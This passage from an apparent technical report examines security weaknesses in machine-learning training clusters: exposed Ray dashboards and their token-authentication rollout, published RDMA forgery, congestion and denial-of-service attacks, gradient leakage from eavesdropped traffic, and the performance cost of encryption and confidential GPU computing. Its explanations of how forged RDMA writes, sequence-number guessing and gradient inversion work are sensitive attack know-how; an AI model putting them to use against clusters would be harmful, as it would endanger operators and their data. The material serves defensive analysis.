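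CISA did not publish its evidence, and it lists the flaw's use in ransomware attacks as unknown. Saglam calls the listing accurate but does not describe any attacks. The best-documented attempt came from RondoDox, a network of hijacked devices whose operators try many known flaws on machines across the internet. In *RondoDox Botnet*, an analysis for the security company Bitsight, Godinho identified 174 vulnerabilities targeted in attacks on the company's decoys. The Ray flaw appeared in these attacks on 24 November 2025, two days before the CVE was public, because a demonstration of the attack was already available.

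That attempt almost certainly failed, because RondoDox's requests identified the sender as "Mozilla", which Ray's old check rejected. Godinho also found mistakes in how the operators used other flaws. The operators stopped using nearly half of the 174 flaws after one day, and by early January 2026 the decoys were recording attacks on only two, neither of them in Ray.

RondoDox also attacked exposed servers directly rather than through a browser. An attacker who can connect directly to an old version of Ray does not need DNS rebinding, because CVE-2023-48022 already lets strangers submit jobs. These attempts therefore show that criminals were following news about Ray closely, but they are poor evidence that anyone had taken over a developer's laptop through a web page. CISA may have known of successful attacks that it did not describe, possibly much later ones, since Godinho's data end in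 February 2026.

An agency could comply with the order and still be vulnerable to the ShadowRay attacks. Upgrading to Ray 2.52.0 stopped a web page from submitting jobs through the browser, but a dashboard exposed to the internet would still accept jobs from anyone unless the operator also turned on authentication.

### Tokens, and when they become the default

Version 2.52.0 was also the first with built-in authentication. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, acknowledged that until then anyone with network access to the dashboard could interact with the cluster. The new system requires every node and every user's program to send a token, which is a secret string, with each request. Ray checks the token at the dashboard and at the services through which the nodes coordinate. Some connections between processes on the same node are exempt.

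Requiring a token would have stopped the ShadowRay attackers from submitting even their first job. It also stops the browser attack, because a hostile page can reach the port but cannot read or guess the token. Saglam's announcement said users could opt out of the feature, but in the released version it was off by default.

In *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, treats that default as a separate vulnerability, CVE-2025-34351, and gives it a severity score of 9.3. As with CVE-2023-48022, anyone who can connect can submit a job. But the developers could no longer argue that authentication had no place in Ray, and they told VulnCheck that they planned to change the default. The record lists only version 2.52.0 as affected, so upgrading to 2.53.0 could clear the alert even though token authentication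 was still off.

In August 2026, Saglam wrote that tokens were still optional and that Anyscale was working to make them the default. Ray's developers have since set out two steps.

| Ray version | Program that starts its own cluster on one machine | Head node started by hand | Other nodes joining a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2.52 | Tokens off unless the user turns them on | Off unless the operator turns them on | Off unless the operator turns them on |
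| From 2.59 | On; Ray creates a token if there is none | On if a token exists; otherwise off, with a warning | Off unless the operator turns them on |
| From 2.61 | On; Ray creates a token if there is none | On; refuses to start without a token | On; cannot join without the same token |

In the middle stage, a head node with no token still starts and accepts jobs from anyone, although it logs a warning. If the head node has a token, another node cannot join until the operator turns on authentication there too, even if the token is already on that machine. An operator in a hurry might respond by turning authentication off everywhere.

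Version 2.61 is much stricter. According to Ray's developers, a node or program with the wrong settings gets an error and never falls back to running without authentication, as with NCCL's encryption option. Operators can still disable tokens, but they must do so on every node and in every program that connects. In their guide to the current release, the developers tell operators to distribute tokens before upgrading to 2.61, which suggests it was not yet out when they wrote this. Most existing clusters probably still run an older version.

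Ray sends tokens unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption, so an eavesdropper can copy one and use it. Tokens do not expire, and a cluster keeps the same one for as long as it runs. Every node holds that token, so a compromised node can submit jobs to the whole cluster. By default, Ray also reuses the token stored on a developer's machine, so anyone who copies it may gain access to every cluster the developer has started from that machine. For these reasons, Ray's developers still advise against putting a cluster directly on the internet without encryption.

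### Who should do the isolating

Ray's developers had a reasonable case in 2023, because a system built to run submitted code has to run it, and a cluster that strangers cannot reach is in little danger from them. Oligo's researchers accept part of this argument. They write that the attackers only used Ray's features as designed, and they call the problem one of configuration. Clusters that use authentication still need isolation. Saglam argues that the isolation boundary should be as tight as possible because every machine inside it is in effect authorized to submit work.

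The argument's weakness is that it relies on users to read the security guidance, learn that the dashboard for monitoring jobs also accepts new ones, check every configuration file they copy, and never misconfigure a firewall. Many Ray users are data scientists who set up a cluster for one project and have no security training. Two years after the CVE, following widely reported attacks and new guidance from the developers, criminals were still finding large clusters with open dashboards. The exposure figures are too rough to estimate what fraction of users made these mistakes, but a single mistake could give attackers control of a thousand of a company's machines.

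The browser flaw is harder to blame on users, because someone who had followed the instructions could still be attacked. The developers were wrong about where the boundary was. Isolation was the only defence, so an error by either the user or the developers was enough to let an attacker in.

Perhaps the best evidence that authentication belonged in Ray is that the developers changed their minds and added it. They did so without changing what jobs can do, and checking a short string takes almost no computation compared with running a job. The larger problem is compatibility, because once tokens are compulsory, any cluster whose nodes do not share one stops working after an upgrade. This helps explain why the developers are introducing the default in stages. Requiring a token would have been less disruptive when Ray had fewer users.

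The platform that runs Ray can provide isolation so that individual users don't have to. Version 3.0 of OpenShift AI, Red Hat's machine-learning platform, gives Ray clusters network isolation and authentication by default. KubeRay, the usual tool for running Ray on Kubernetes, can create a separate token for each cluster and deliver it to the nodes. Once an operator has set this up, Ray rejects jobs submitted without the token and returns an error message explaining how to supply it. People who start Ray by hand on rented machines have no platform team to do this, so they have to turn on token authentication themselves until they upgrade to Ray 2.61.

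## Weaknesses of RDMA, the protocol that carries gradients between machines

A Ray token controls who can start a job on a cluster, but it does not protect the gradients the job sends between nodes. In most large clusters, those gradients travel by remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card write directly into another machine's memory while that machine's processor does other work. Since 2021, researchers have published ways to forge RDMA packets, cut connections and slow down other users' traffic, but they tested nearly all of these attacks on storage systems or simple benchmarks. How much the attacks threaten a training run depends on how closely its traffic resembles the traffic in those tests and whether an attacker could get into the position the attack requires.

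### Writing to another machine's memory

In ordinary networking, the operating system receives each packet, works out which program it belongs to and copies the data into that program's memory. At hundreds of gigabits per second, this can delay training, according to *The Life of a Token* (2026), a study of the network traffic that language models produce. RDMA bypasses the operating system by letting the network card write data directly into the program's memory. With an extension called GPUDirect, the card can also write directly into a GPU's memory, so gradients don't pass through main memory.

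Before two programs can use RDMA, each must register a block of memory with its network card and get a memory key, a 32-bit number that the other program must supply to use the block. Each also creates a queue pair, which is its end of the connection and consists of two lists of work for the card, one for sending and one for receiving. The card assigns the queue pair a 24-bit number. The programs then exchange their queue pair numbers, memory keys, memory addresses and starting packet sequence numbers. A presentation at Netdev, a conference on Linux networking, shows this exchange happening over TCP before any RDMA traffic.

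To write data, the sending card puts the receiver's queue pair number, the next sequence number, the target address and the memory key in the packet's header. *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger et al., 2022) describes how the receiving card processes the packet. The card verifies the checksums, looks up the queue pair, and confirms that the packet came from the network address on record for the other end. It then checks that the sequence number is the one it expects and that the key permits access to the target address. The card writes the data if every check passes and drops the packet otherwise. The receiving program isn't notified in either case.

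### InfiniBand and Ethernet

RDMA traffic usually runs over InfiniBand or RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE). InfiniBand has its own switches and cards, and a central program called the subnet manager assigns an address to every port. RoCE sends the same RDMA packets over Ethernet. Its second version wraps them in ordinary internet packets, which standard routers can forward and standard tools can inspect. Xing, Hsu and colleagues explain in *Bedrock* that cloud companies tend to choose RoCE because it works with Ethernet equipment.

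InfiniBand and Ethernet use the same queue pairs, sequence numbers and memory keys for RDMA, so they share most of their weaknesses. On Ethernet, a machine's administrator can give it another machine's IP address. Taranov and colleagues found that a node's administrator could also change the address of its own InfiniBand card, although engineers generally believed that only the subnet manager could set it. The subnet manager corrected the address after a few seconds, but that was long enough to inject packets. Choosing InfiniBand keeps out people who have no connection to the network, but not someone who controls a node.

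### Why a valid packet can be a forgery

In the packet header, the queue pair number identifies the destination, the sequence number is used to detect missing packets, and the memory key identifies the block of memory the sender wants to use. *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) warns that anyone with a valid key and the matching address can read or write that memory without further authentication. The key travels unencrypted in every write, so anyone who can see one packet can copy it. NCCL's TLS option does not prevent this, because it does not cover RDMA traffic.

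The header also omits the number of the sender's queue pair, because each connection has only two ends and the receiving card can look up the other one. But the card identifies the other end by its network address, which all the programs on a machine may share. If two of them send to the same queue pair, the card cannot tell their packets apart.

### Guessing the numbers

*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) examined whether an attacker who cannot see a connection's packets could guess its numbers, and found this fairly easy on cards from Broadcom and Mellanox, which is now part of NVIDIA. According to the summary by Xing and colleagues, the cards numbered queue pairs in order, so an attacker who opened a connection and got number 500 could infer that the lower numbers were also valid. Broadcom's memory keys rose by 256 each time, and other keys had little randomness. The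 addresses were also predictable, because the usual defence of placing programs at random locations does not cover memory exposed through RDMA.

Many open-source programs always started RDMA sequence numbers from the same value, which made them easy to guess. Even a random start leaves only 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possibilities, and an attacker could try them all in 10 seconds with a Mellanox card or 23 seconds with a Broadcom card. TCP's sequence numbers have 32 bits, so the same search would take about 43 minutes at the Mellanox card's rate.

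Forging packets this way required administrator rights on a machine elsewhere on the network, because operating systems do not normally let other users write their own packet headers. Other attacks needed no special rights. A user could open queue pairs until the card had none left, which took about 33,000 on a Broadcom card and 261,000 on a Mellanox one. A user could also send a server more requests than its card could process. One or two machines doing this cut other users' read speed to between an eighth and a tenth of normal.

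Programmers also made little use of RDMA's existing protections. A program can put its clients in separate protection domains, so that one client's connection cannot use another's memory even with the right key. But many of the programs that Rothenberger and colleagues studied put all clients in a single domain. Xing and colleagues later examined 13 public RDMA systems and found that none used memory windows, which can restrict a piece of memory to one queue pair.

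### Forgery without administrator rights

NeVerMore, by an overlapping group at ETH Zurich, removed the need for administrator rights. In its main attack, an ordinary user of the victim's machine who shares the same network card creates a queue pair and points it at the far end of the victim's connection. None of the cards blocked this, and the far end accepted the packets as the victim's.

The researchers tested 31 cards of five models: Mellanox's ConnectX-3, ConnectX-5 and ConnectX-6 Dx, and two from Broadcom. All five numbered their queue pairs in order from a fixed starting point after a restart. On a ConnectX-6 Dx, they went through every sequence number in 1.6 seconds. The attack worked on both RoCE and InfiniBand. It also worked through IPsec, a standard for encrypting network packets, because all users of a machine shared one encrypted link.

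The attacks targeted a protocol that lets a machine use another machine's solid-state drives over RDMA. In the first, an ordinary user could change data on a remote drive without permission. The second is closer to what an attacker would want to do to a gradient. When a client requested data, a forged write with the sequence number that the client's network card expected next reached the client's buffer before the genuine data. The card then discarded the genuine data because it had already received that sequence number, so the client read the attacker's data instead.

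This second attack worked against SPDK, a storage toolkit that kept its buffers at known addresses and used one memory key for all of them. The Linux kernel's version of the protocol was mostly resistant because it gives each buffer a short-lived key. A training library that keeps the same buffers and keys for a whole run would be closer to SPDK.

### What has changed since

These experiments are more than four years old, and many clusters now use newer cards. Taranov and colleagues reported the flaws to Mellanox, Broadcom and Intel before publication and proposed adding the sender's queue pair number to the packet format. This fix would require changing the standard and then the cards, and there is no public sign that it has happened.

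Linux developers have at least partly addressed one other attack in the paper. Many programs open and close RDMA connections through a service called the connection manager, which accepted messages from any queue pair on the network. An ordinary user could therefore send a false notice that a connection had closed. The notice did not break the connection, but storage programs responded by closing it.

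In June 2023, Srouji submitted *RDMA/uverbs*, a patch that stops ordinary users from setting privileged queue keys, numbers that the InfiniBand standard reserves for trusted software. The patch probably blocks false notices from ordinary users, since messages to the connection manager need such a key, but it cites only the standard, not NeVerMore. NVIDIA first shipped the restriction turned off to give customers time to update their programs, and planned to turn it on in the next release. Haddad later proposed a setting that lets administrators lift the restriction, in *Add support to set privileged qkey parameter*. Operators therefore cannot assume that a particular node enforces the restriction just because the patch dates from 2023.

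The patch does not affect the forged writes, which use a different kind of connection. No public test shows that newer cards choose their queue pair numbers or memory keys at random. *RoCE BALBOA* (Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025) still describes the protocol's keys and sequence checks as insufficient, but it cites the earlier papers instead of testing current cards. NVIDIA may have improved its newer cards without publicizing it.

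Flaws in individual cards are easier to fix than the packet format. Vulners' *CVE-2023-0203* describes one in the ConnectX-5, ConnectX-6 and ConnectX-6 Dx that let an ordinary user cause a denial of service, and lists only firmware before 35.1012 as affected. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23351* (2026) gives a score of 9.0 to a more serious flaw, made public in July 2026, that may let a user run code on ConnectX and BlueField cards themselves. The user needs access to a virtual function, a share of a card that looks to its user like a separate card. Someone who controlled the card would not have to guess any keys, because the card checks them. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-54609* (2026) advises installing NVIDIA's latest patches but gives no version numbers. For operators whose tenants share cards, this flaw is probably more urgent than anything in the older papers.

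### Slowing traffic down

An attacker can disrupt a training run without writing to anyone's memory, by forging congestion notices. When an Ethernet switch is congested, it marks the packets passing through, and the receiver responds with notices that make the sender slow down. RDMA does not protect these notices. In Taranov and colleagues' test, an attacker with administrator access to another machine forged them and cut a connection from 2,713 megabytes a second to 0.04. The attacker needed to know only the victim's queue pair number. IPsec between the nodes would have blocked the forgeries.

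*RDMA Congestion Control*, by Snyder, Lebeck and Zhuo, describes an attack that needs no forged packets. The researchers connected six servers with 100-gigabit ConnectX-5 cards and had two senders compete for one link. By opening several queue pairs while the victim used one, the attacker took 72% of the bandwidth. When the researchers turned congestion control off, the switch divided the link fairly, so congestion control was causing the imbalance.

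A second method relies on new queue pairs starting at full speed and slowing down only when reports of congestion arrive. An attacker who keeps switching to new queue pairs can therefore avoid slowing down, although ConnectX-5 cards resist this in their normal configuration. Snyder and colleagues also describe a version in which a training job keeps rearranging the ring it uses for all-reduce, so that each machine always has a new neighbour to send to at full speed. They did not test this version separately.

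*LoRDMA*, presented by Wang, Zhang and colleagues at the NDSS security conference in 2024, describes an attack that can slow traffic even when it shares no link with the attacker's. RoCE networks try never to lose packets, so a switch whose queue is filling up signals the machine or switch before it to pause. The attackers send short bursts from several machines at once to one switch port. The resulting pauses spread backwards through the network and fill other queues, where congestion control slows down senders that had nothing to do with the bursts. These senders lose speed within microseconds but recover slowly, so the attackers can keep them slow while sending nothing most of the time.

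In simulations, attackers who controlled about 2% of the machines could slow nearly every connection in the network. On a real cloud cluster, the attack reduced communication performance by 18% to 56% in NCCL Tests, NVIDIA's benchmark for collective operations.

Tenants who share a single card can do even more damage to one another. In *Noisy Neighbor*, Kim, Park and Kim (2025) ran two containers (isolated programs on one machine) that shared a BlueField-3 through virtual functions. The card is a newer model than any in the 2022 tests. When one container flooded it with small requests, the other's bandwidth fell from 26.6 to 1.6 gigabits a second. The attacker used less than 5 gigabits a second, so a monitor that checks only for heavy traffic might miss it.

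### From storage to gradients

Of these experiments, the NCCL test in LoRDMA comes closest to training. It used real collective operations but did not train a model. There appears to be no published experiment in which forged RDMA packets changed a gradient or exposed the weights of a running job.

The slowdown should carry over to training fairly directly. In the earlier example, an all-reduce for an 8-billion-weight model took 0.56 seconds. If its throughput fell by 18% to 56%, it would take between 0.68 and 1.28 seconds. With 0.5 seconds of computation per step and no overlap between computation and communication, each step would grow from 1.06 seconds to between 1.18 and 1.78. The trained model would still be correct, but the run could take up to two thirds longer, or somewhat less with overlap.

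It is much less clear whether forged writes would work. NCCL also uses RDMA writes into prepared buffers, so an attacker could try to replace gradients the way the storage attack replaced genuine data. A successful forgery would corrupt a gradient, and with it every copy of the model. But timing would be harder, because a connection that carries 50 gigabytes a second in 4-kilobyte packets goes through all 16.8 million sequence numbers in about 1.4 seconds, so the correct number changes constantly during an exchange. The attacker might do better between exchanges, when the number doesn't change, but the next exchange may overwrite the forged data.

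A badly timed forgery is more likely to stop a run than to corrupt it. If the receiving card accepts a forged packet, it moves on to the next sequence number and discards the genuine packet with the old number. A malformed packet can also put the queue pair into an error state, which ends the connection. To operators, this would look like one of the network failures that are common in large runs. *SHIFT* (2025) describes software that survives such failures by resending the data through another network card in the same node, which works because most training transfers can be repeated safely. The software was designed for accidental faults, though, and an attacker who can break one connection may be able to break its replacement.

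The false disconnection notices probably do not threaten NCCL, because it sets up its RDMA connections over its own TCP connections instead of using the connection manager. The notices could still interrupt storage that holds training data or checkpoints.

If someone corrupted a gradient, the operator might never find out how. Xing and colleagues point out that RDMA writes bypass the software that normally keeps security logs, so the receiving machine may have no record of them. The lack of known attacks is therefore somewhat less reassuring, though the positions an attacker would need are a better reason to think such attacks are rare.

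### Getting onto the cluster's network

| Attack | Position the attacker needs | Traffic in the experiment | Where a training run would face it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged packets (Rothenberger and colleagues) | Administrator on another machine | General RDMA | Networks shared with other tenants |
| Forged packets (Taranov and colleagues) | Ordinary user of the same node and card | Remote storage | Nodes shared between users |
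| False congestion notices (Taranov and colleagues) | Administrator on another machine | Speed benchmark | Networks shared with other tenants |
| Extra queue pairs (Snyder and colleagues) | Any job that shares a link | Speed benchmark | Clusters that run several jobs |
| Short bursts (Wang and colleagues) | Several machines on the network | NCCL benchmark | Clusters that run several jobs |
| Flooded card (Kim and colleagues) | Container on the same node | Speed benchmark | Nodes shared between users |

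An attacker on the internet cannot reach any of these positions without a foothold in the cluster. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) argues that training is less exposed than serving a finished model to users, because training happens on a few tightly managed clusters while finished models are copied to rented machines in many places. The paper does not measure this, but it fits the way companies run their largest jobs. Such a job usually has whole nodes to itself, so a hostile user cannot share its card unless someone has already broken in.

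An intruder who has broken into a node, for example through an open Ray dashboard, has little need to forge RDMA packets. If the node is part of the training run, the intruder already controls a worker and can send false gradients directly. Forging packets would also let the intruder pose as a different worker, which could defeat a check that traces bad gradients to the worker that sent them.

Forgery is more useful to an intruder whose node belongs to a different job on the same network, or to a customer who rents a whole machine and is its administrator. Such a customer already has the access that ReDMArk's packet forgery requires. The operator then has to keep one tenant's packets from reaching another's nodes, or at least have switches reject packets with a false sender address. Xing and colleagues built such a check into programmable switches without slowing RDMA transfers. Not every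 cluster has these switches, however, and Taranov and colleagues note that the check cannot distinguish forged congestion notices from real ones.

Tenants with separate addresses can still slow each other down if their traffic crosses the same links. The attacker in Snyder's work needed only to have permission to run a job and to open more connections than its neighbour. A colleague might do the same to finish sooner.

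## What it costs to encrypt training traffic

Encrypting RDMA packets and authenticating them with a secret key would defeat most of the forgeries researchers have demonstrated and keep anyone who taps a cable from reading the data. Training clusters do neither by default, and the usual reason is speed. Whether that reason is good enough depends on what an eavesdropper would gain and how much encryption would slow training.

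### What an eavesdropper would gain

The most valuable data on the network is the model itself, which third-stage sharded training sends in both the forward and backward passes of every step. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, counted two collections of weights in the forward pass and one in the backward pass for GPT-2 XL, an early language model with about 1.5 billion weights. Because the weights change very little between steps near the end of training, an eavesdropper who records a single late step gets a model almost as good as the finished one. For a model with 8 billion weights, that recording would be 16 GB.

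Plain data parallelism sends gradients instead. Training software usually transmits information about the model and not the dataset, as AWS's customer guide *Protect Communications Between ML Compute Instances in a Distributed Training Job* states. But workers compute gradients from the training data, and an eavesdropper can sometimes recover some of that data from them, which is called gradient leakage. *LLM Security* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) classes it with data poisoning and backdoors as an attack on training.

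For a single token, recovering a layer's input from its gradients can be simple division. Suppose the layer multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix and adds an offset to each result. If e is the error that reaches the layer in the backward pass, each row of the matrix gradient is x multiplied by one entry of e, and the offset gradient is e itself. Dividing a row of the matrix gradient by the matching entry of the offset gradient gives x exactly.

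With more tokens, the gradient is a sum of such products, and the division gives only a blend. Some information survives as long as the batch has fewer tokens than the layer has inputs, because the rows of the gradient are then mixtures of a limited set of vectors. In the first layer, an attacker who has the model's table of token vectors can test which of them could be in the mixture. A layer in a model with 8 billion weights typically has about 4,096 inputs. Once the batch contains that many different input vectors, every token vector passes the test and the attacker learns nothing from it.

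Large pretraining runs usually exceed this limit. If 512 workers divide a step of 4.2 million tokens, each worker's gradient covers about 8,200 tokens. The limit applies to each worker's share because an eavesdropper can undo the all-reduce. In a ring, an eavesdropper who taps the links on both sides of a worker can subtract the incoming values from the outgoing ones to recover that worker's gradient, apart from rounding errors.

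Fine-tuning is more exposed than pretraining. A hospital that adapts a model on eight patient notes of 200 tokens each produces gradients from only 1,600 tokens, well below the limit. Other methods guess a text, compute its gradient and adjust the guess until that gradient matches the observed one. These get harder as the batch grows, but there is no clear cut-off. The weights are therefore the stronger reason to encrypt pretraining traffic, but the gradients may be the stronger reason when fine-tuning on private records.

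### Where each protection leaves the data readable

Engineers can encrypt traffic at several levels of the network, and the level determines who can still read it.

MACsec encrypts the traffic on each cable separately. Each switch decrypts every packet that arrives and encrypts it again for the next cable, so the data is readable inside the switch. In a network with three layers of switches, a packet may pass through five switches. MACsec therefore suits an operator who trusts the switches but not the cables, for example where fibre runs between buildings.

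IPsec encrypts packets between two machines, so the switches that carry them can't read them. It usually uses one key for each pair of machines, regardless of who is using them, which is why it didn't stop the NeVerMore forgeries. PSP, a protocol that Google published in 2022, also encrypts traffic between machines but gives each connection its own key. The receiving network card can recompute that key from a master key and a number in the packet, so it doesn't have to store thousands of keys.

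*sRDMA* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2020) proposes a security protocol specifically for RDMA, unlike IPsec and PSP, which are general-purpose. The network cards, which were programmable in the paper's implementation, encrypt and authenticate each message with symmetric cryptography, where both ends hold the same secret key. The protocol did not become part of the RDMA standard, but it influenced Ultra Ethernet, a newer standard backed by AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft and others for networks in AI clusters. In *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), the standard's designers list sRDMA and ReDMArk among the inspirations for its optional security layer.

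That layer encrypts traffic within a "secure domain", a set of endpoints that all hold the same key. An operator can give each job its own domain, which keeps one tenant from reading or forging another's packets even when they share every switch.

| Protection | Who shares a key | Where the data is readable | Who can still get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Two devices joined by a cable | Every switch on the route and both machines | Anyone who controls a switch |
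| IPsec | Usually two machines | Both machines | Another user of the same machine |
| PSP | The two ends of a connection | Both machines | The owner of either machine |
| sRDMA | Two network cards | Both machines | The owner of either machine |
| Ultra Ethernet security | All endpoints in a domain, such as one job | Every machine in the domain | Any compromised member |

Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* recommends combining MACsec, IPsec and the Ultra Ethernet layer. The article was produced for Rambus, which sells hardware designs for all three. The advice makes some sense because one may protect a cable and another a training job, but an operator with one building and one tenant would gain little from using all three. *Ethernet fabrics for AI Networking* (Vaidya, 2026), a presentation by an engineer at the chipmaker Broadcom, treats MACsec, PSP and Ultra Ethernet's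 group keys more as alternatives for different kinds of network.

Ultra Ethernet's check covers the packet's headers and the sender's network address as well as its contents, so an outsider can no longer succeed by guessing sequence numbers or copying a memory key. It does not cover congestion marks, because switches have to write them while a packet is in transit and Ultra Ethernet gives switches no keys. Someone who controls a switch or a cable could still slow a training run by marking packets falsely.

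The integrity check adds a 16-byte tag to each packet, which is 0.4% of a 4-kilobyte packet, and the network card does the encryption. In principle, this should slow a training run very little. However, there appears to be no public measurement of a large run with Ultra Ethernet's encryption layer turned on, and the claims that it runs at full speed come from companies that sell the hardware.

### Fifty million keys or one

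Sharing one key across a domain looks careless until one counts the alternative. If every pair of endpoints has its own key, n endpoints need n(n−1)/2 keys. For 10,000 endpoints, that is

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 keys

If every pair of endpoints in a 10,000-endpoint cluster had its own key, each endpoint would hold 9,999 keys. At 32 bytes each, they would take up about 320 kilobytes, which is little for a server but a lot for the fast memory on a network card that has to find the right key for every packet. Replacing all the keys once an hour would require almost 14,000 key exchanges a second across the cluster.

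This is an upper bound, because most pairs never communicate. A single ring of 10,000 workers has only 10,000 links. Models with many experts need far more links, but a group of 96 has only 4,560 pairs. An operator could probably manage separate keys for the connections that a given job uses, but those connections change from job to job, and Ultra Ethernet lets any two endpoints start exchanging data without setting up a connection first.

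With a group key, a management service sends one secret to every member, and any member can immediately decrypt a packet from any other. A valid tag shows only that the sender holds the group's key, not which member sent the packet. A compromised worker can therefore read any of the job's traffic it intercepts and pose as any other worker, as with NCCL's shared-key option. A stolen key exposes everything the group sends until the service replaces it, and removing an untrusted member requires giving all the others a new key.

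The shared key also creates a technical danger, because AES-GCM, the default cipher, needs a different number, called a nonce, for every packet encrypted under the same key. If two packets share a nonce, an eavesdropper can combine them to cancel out the encryption, leaving the difference between the two messages, and can also start to work out how to forge authentication tags. A single sender can avoid repeats by counting, but thousands of senders sharing a key must also avoid using each other's nonces.

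Ultra Ethernet reduces the danger by letting each sender use its own key, which it derives from the group key and its address. Separate keys also last longer, which matters because each key can safely encrypt only a limited number of packets. Hoefler and colleagues put that limit at between 2²⁷ and 2³⁴·⁵ packets, depending on the assumptions. A card sending 50 GB a second in 4-kilobyte packets sends about 12 million packets a second, so it would reach the strict limit in 11 seconds and the loose one in 33 minutes. If 10,000 cards shared a key directly, they would reach even the loose limit in a fifth of a second. The standard allows senders to derive a fresh key automatically as their packet count rises, and a large cluster would practically have to use this feature.

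Derived keys do not protect against a compromised worker, because every member knows the group key and everyone's address, and can use them to derive the other members' keys.

### Emulating encrypted GPUs

None of these five protections hides data from the owner of a machine, which requires a trusted execution environment. In NVIDIA's version, the training program runs in a protected virtual machine on the CPU and in a protected mode on the GPU. The design treats data as safe only inside the CPU and GPU packages. In its strictest form, the chips must encrypt everything that passes between them, including the gradients that GPUs in the same node exchange over NVLink.

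Lee and colleagues emulated encrypted training on H100 GPUs to measure its overhead, because NVIDIA had not released drivers that supported it for several GPUs in one virtual machine. They wrote GPU programs that encrypted, decrypted and checked each message with AES-GCM, which NVIDIA also uses, and added them to ordinary data-parallel training in PyTorch. On a single GPU, where they could compare the emulation with NVIDIA's implementation, it came within 16% for image models and within 1.3% on average for language models. However, this comparison mainly tested transfers between the CPU and the GPU, while traffic between GPUs dominated the later results.

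On four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average across six models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. On eight GPUs, it took about 16 times as long on average, and 81.8 times as long for GPT-2 XL.

A ring all-reduce is poorly suited to this kind of encryption because each GPU must decrypt every chunk it receives and encrypt every chunk it sends. With n GPUs, the ring takes 2(n−1) rounds, so each GPU performs 4(n−1) encryption and decryption operations, or 12 with four GPUs.

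PyTorch divides the gradient into many separate all-reduces so that communication can overlap with computation. GPT-2 XL needed 142 all-reduces per step, which required 1,704 cryptographic operations on every GPU. ResNet-50, a small image model, needed 5 all-reduces and 60 operations. Each ResNet-50 step took 3.29 times as long on four GPUs.

Encryption overhead seems to depend more on the number of messages than on the volume of data. Going from two GPUs to four increases the data each one sends by half, but the overhead tripled, as did the number of operations. Lee and colleagues therefore made PyTorch wait until it had about 430 MB of gradients, instead of 44 MB, before starting an all-reduce. This cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9. The overhead per transfer was 1.6 times as high, but the total fell by 90%. Doubling the threshold to about 860 MB made things worse, since it eliminated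 only one more transfer.

With the larger transfers, GPT-2 XL on four GPUs still took 3.03 times as long as it did without protection. That figure is a little uncertain, because the paper also states that the change made the protected run 7.31 times faster, which would reduce the slowdown from 41.6 times to 5.7, not 3.03.

Two other arrangements fit this pattern. Under encryption, tree all-reduces were on average 1.81 times slower than ring all-reduces, because a GPU in the middle of the tree has to decrypt messages from two children while the others wait. Sharded training of GPT-2 XL on two GPUs took only 21% longer than without protection. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the smaller exchanges, but having fewer of them may matter as much, since sharded training needed just five collective operations per step. The low overhead is useful because sharded training is also the kind that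 sends the model's weights between GPUs.

### Measurements on real machines

The 41.6 figure is a poor basis for a budget. The encryption ran as ordinary GPU programs, which took computing power from training and may be much slower than NVIDIA's own circuits. GPT-2 XL also processed only one example at a time, which left very little computation to overlap with the encryption.

By June 2026, protected training could be tested directly. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) compared training with and without protection on two machines, one with eight H200 GPUs and the other with eight newer B300s. They fine-tuned language models in full and with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Protection reduced training throughput by 18% to 32%. The table converts their figures into the same form as the earlier ones.

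| Test | GPUs | NVLink encrypted | Time compared with unprotected training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, six models, default settings | 4 H100 (emulated) | Yes | 8.68× on average |
| Lee and colleagues, GPT-2 XL, larger transfers | 4 H100 (emulated) | Yes | 3.03× |
| Lee and colleagues, GPT-2 XL, sharded | 2 H100 (emulated) | Yes | 1.21× |
| Verma and Drean, Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 8 H200 | No | 1.48× |
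| Verma and Drean, Gemma 4 31B, full | 8 H200 | No | 1.22× |
| Verma and Drean, Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 8 B300 | Yes | 1.42× |
| Verma and Drean, Llama 3.3 70B, full | 8 B300 | Yes | 1.27× |

Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which sells confidential computing and would benefit from low overhead figures. Their results are still less favorable than NVIDIA's claim of "nearly identical throughput" on Blackwell, the B300's generation. They could find no published measurements of that throughput. Each of their figures comes from a single run per setting, typically over 80 to 100 steps, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

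The H200 results also don't test what Lee and colleagues emulated, because NVIDIA leaves NVLink unencrypted on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. On these GPUs, it only blocks outside access to the group. An owner who could physically tap the connections between the GPUs could read the gradients, which Blackwell encrypts.

Verma and Drean found almost the same delay in communication between GPUs on Blackwell as on the earlier generation, roughly 10 to 15 microseconds for each exchange. Large transfers on Blackwell kept 89% of their normal speed. They conclude that encrypting the link adds little overhead and that most of the delay comes from preparing each operation in protected mode. As in the emulation, a few large messages have much less overhead than many small ones, which is the result that matters most to a programmer.

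Protected mode also adds overhead between the CPU and the GPU. The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's memory directly, so the CPU encrypts the data and copies it to a shared staging area. Starting a single GPU operation on the B300 took 26 microseconds instead of 7.4. Full fine-tuning lost less speed than LoRA because each step contained more computation, so the fixed overhead was a smaller share of the total time. Pretraining has even more computation per step and might lose even less speed.

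Blackwell's stricter design also rules out a useful feature of NVLink switches. The switches can normally add up the GPUs' numbers during an all-reduce, which saves traffic and GPU time. On Blackwell they lie outside the trust boundary and receive only encrypted data, so NVIDIA turns this feature off and the GPUs fall back to ring and tree algorithms.

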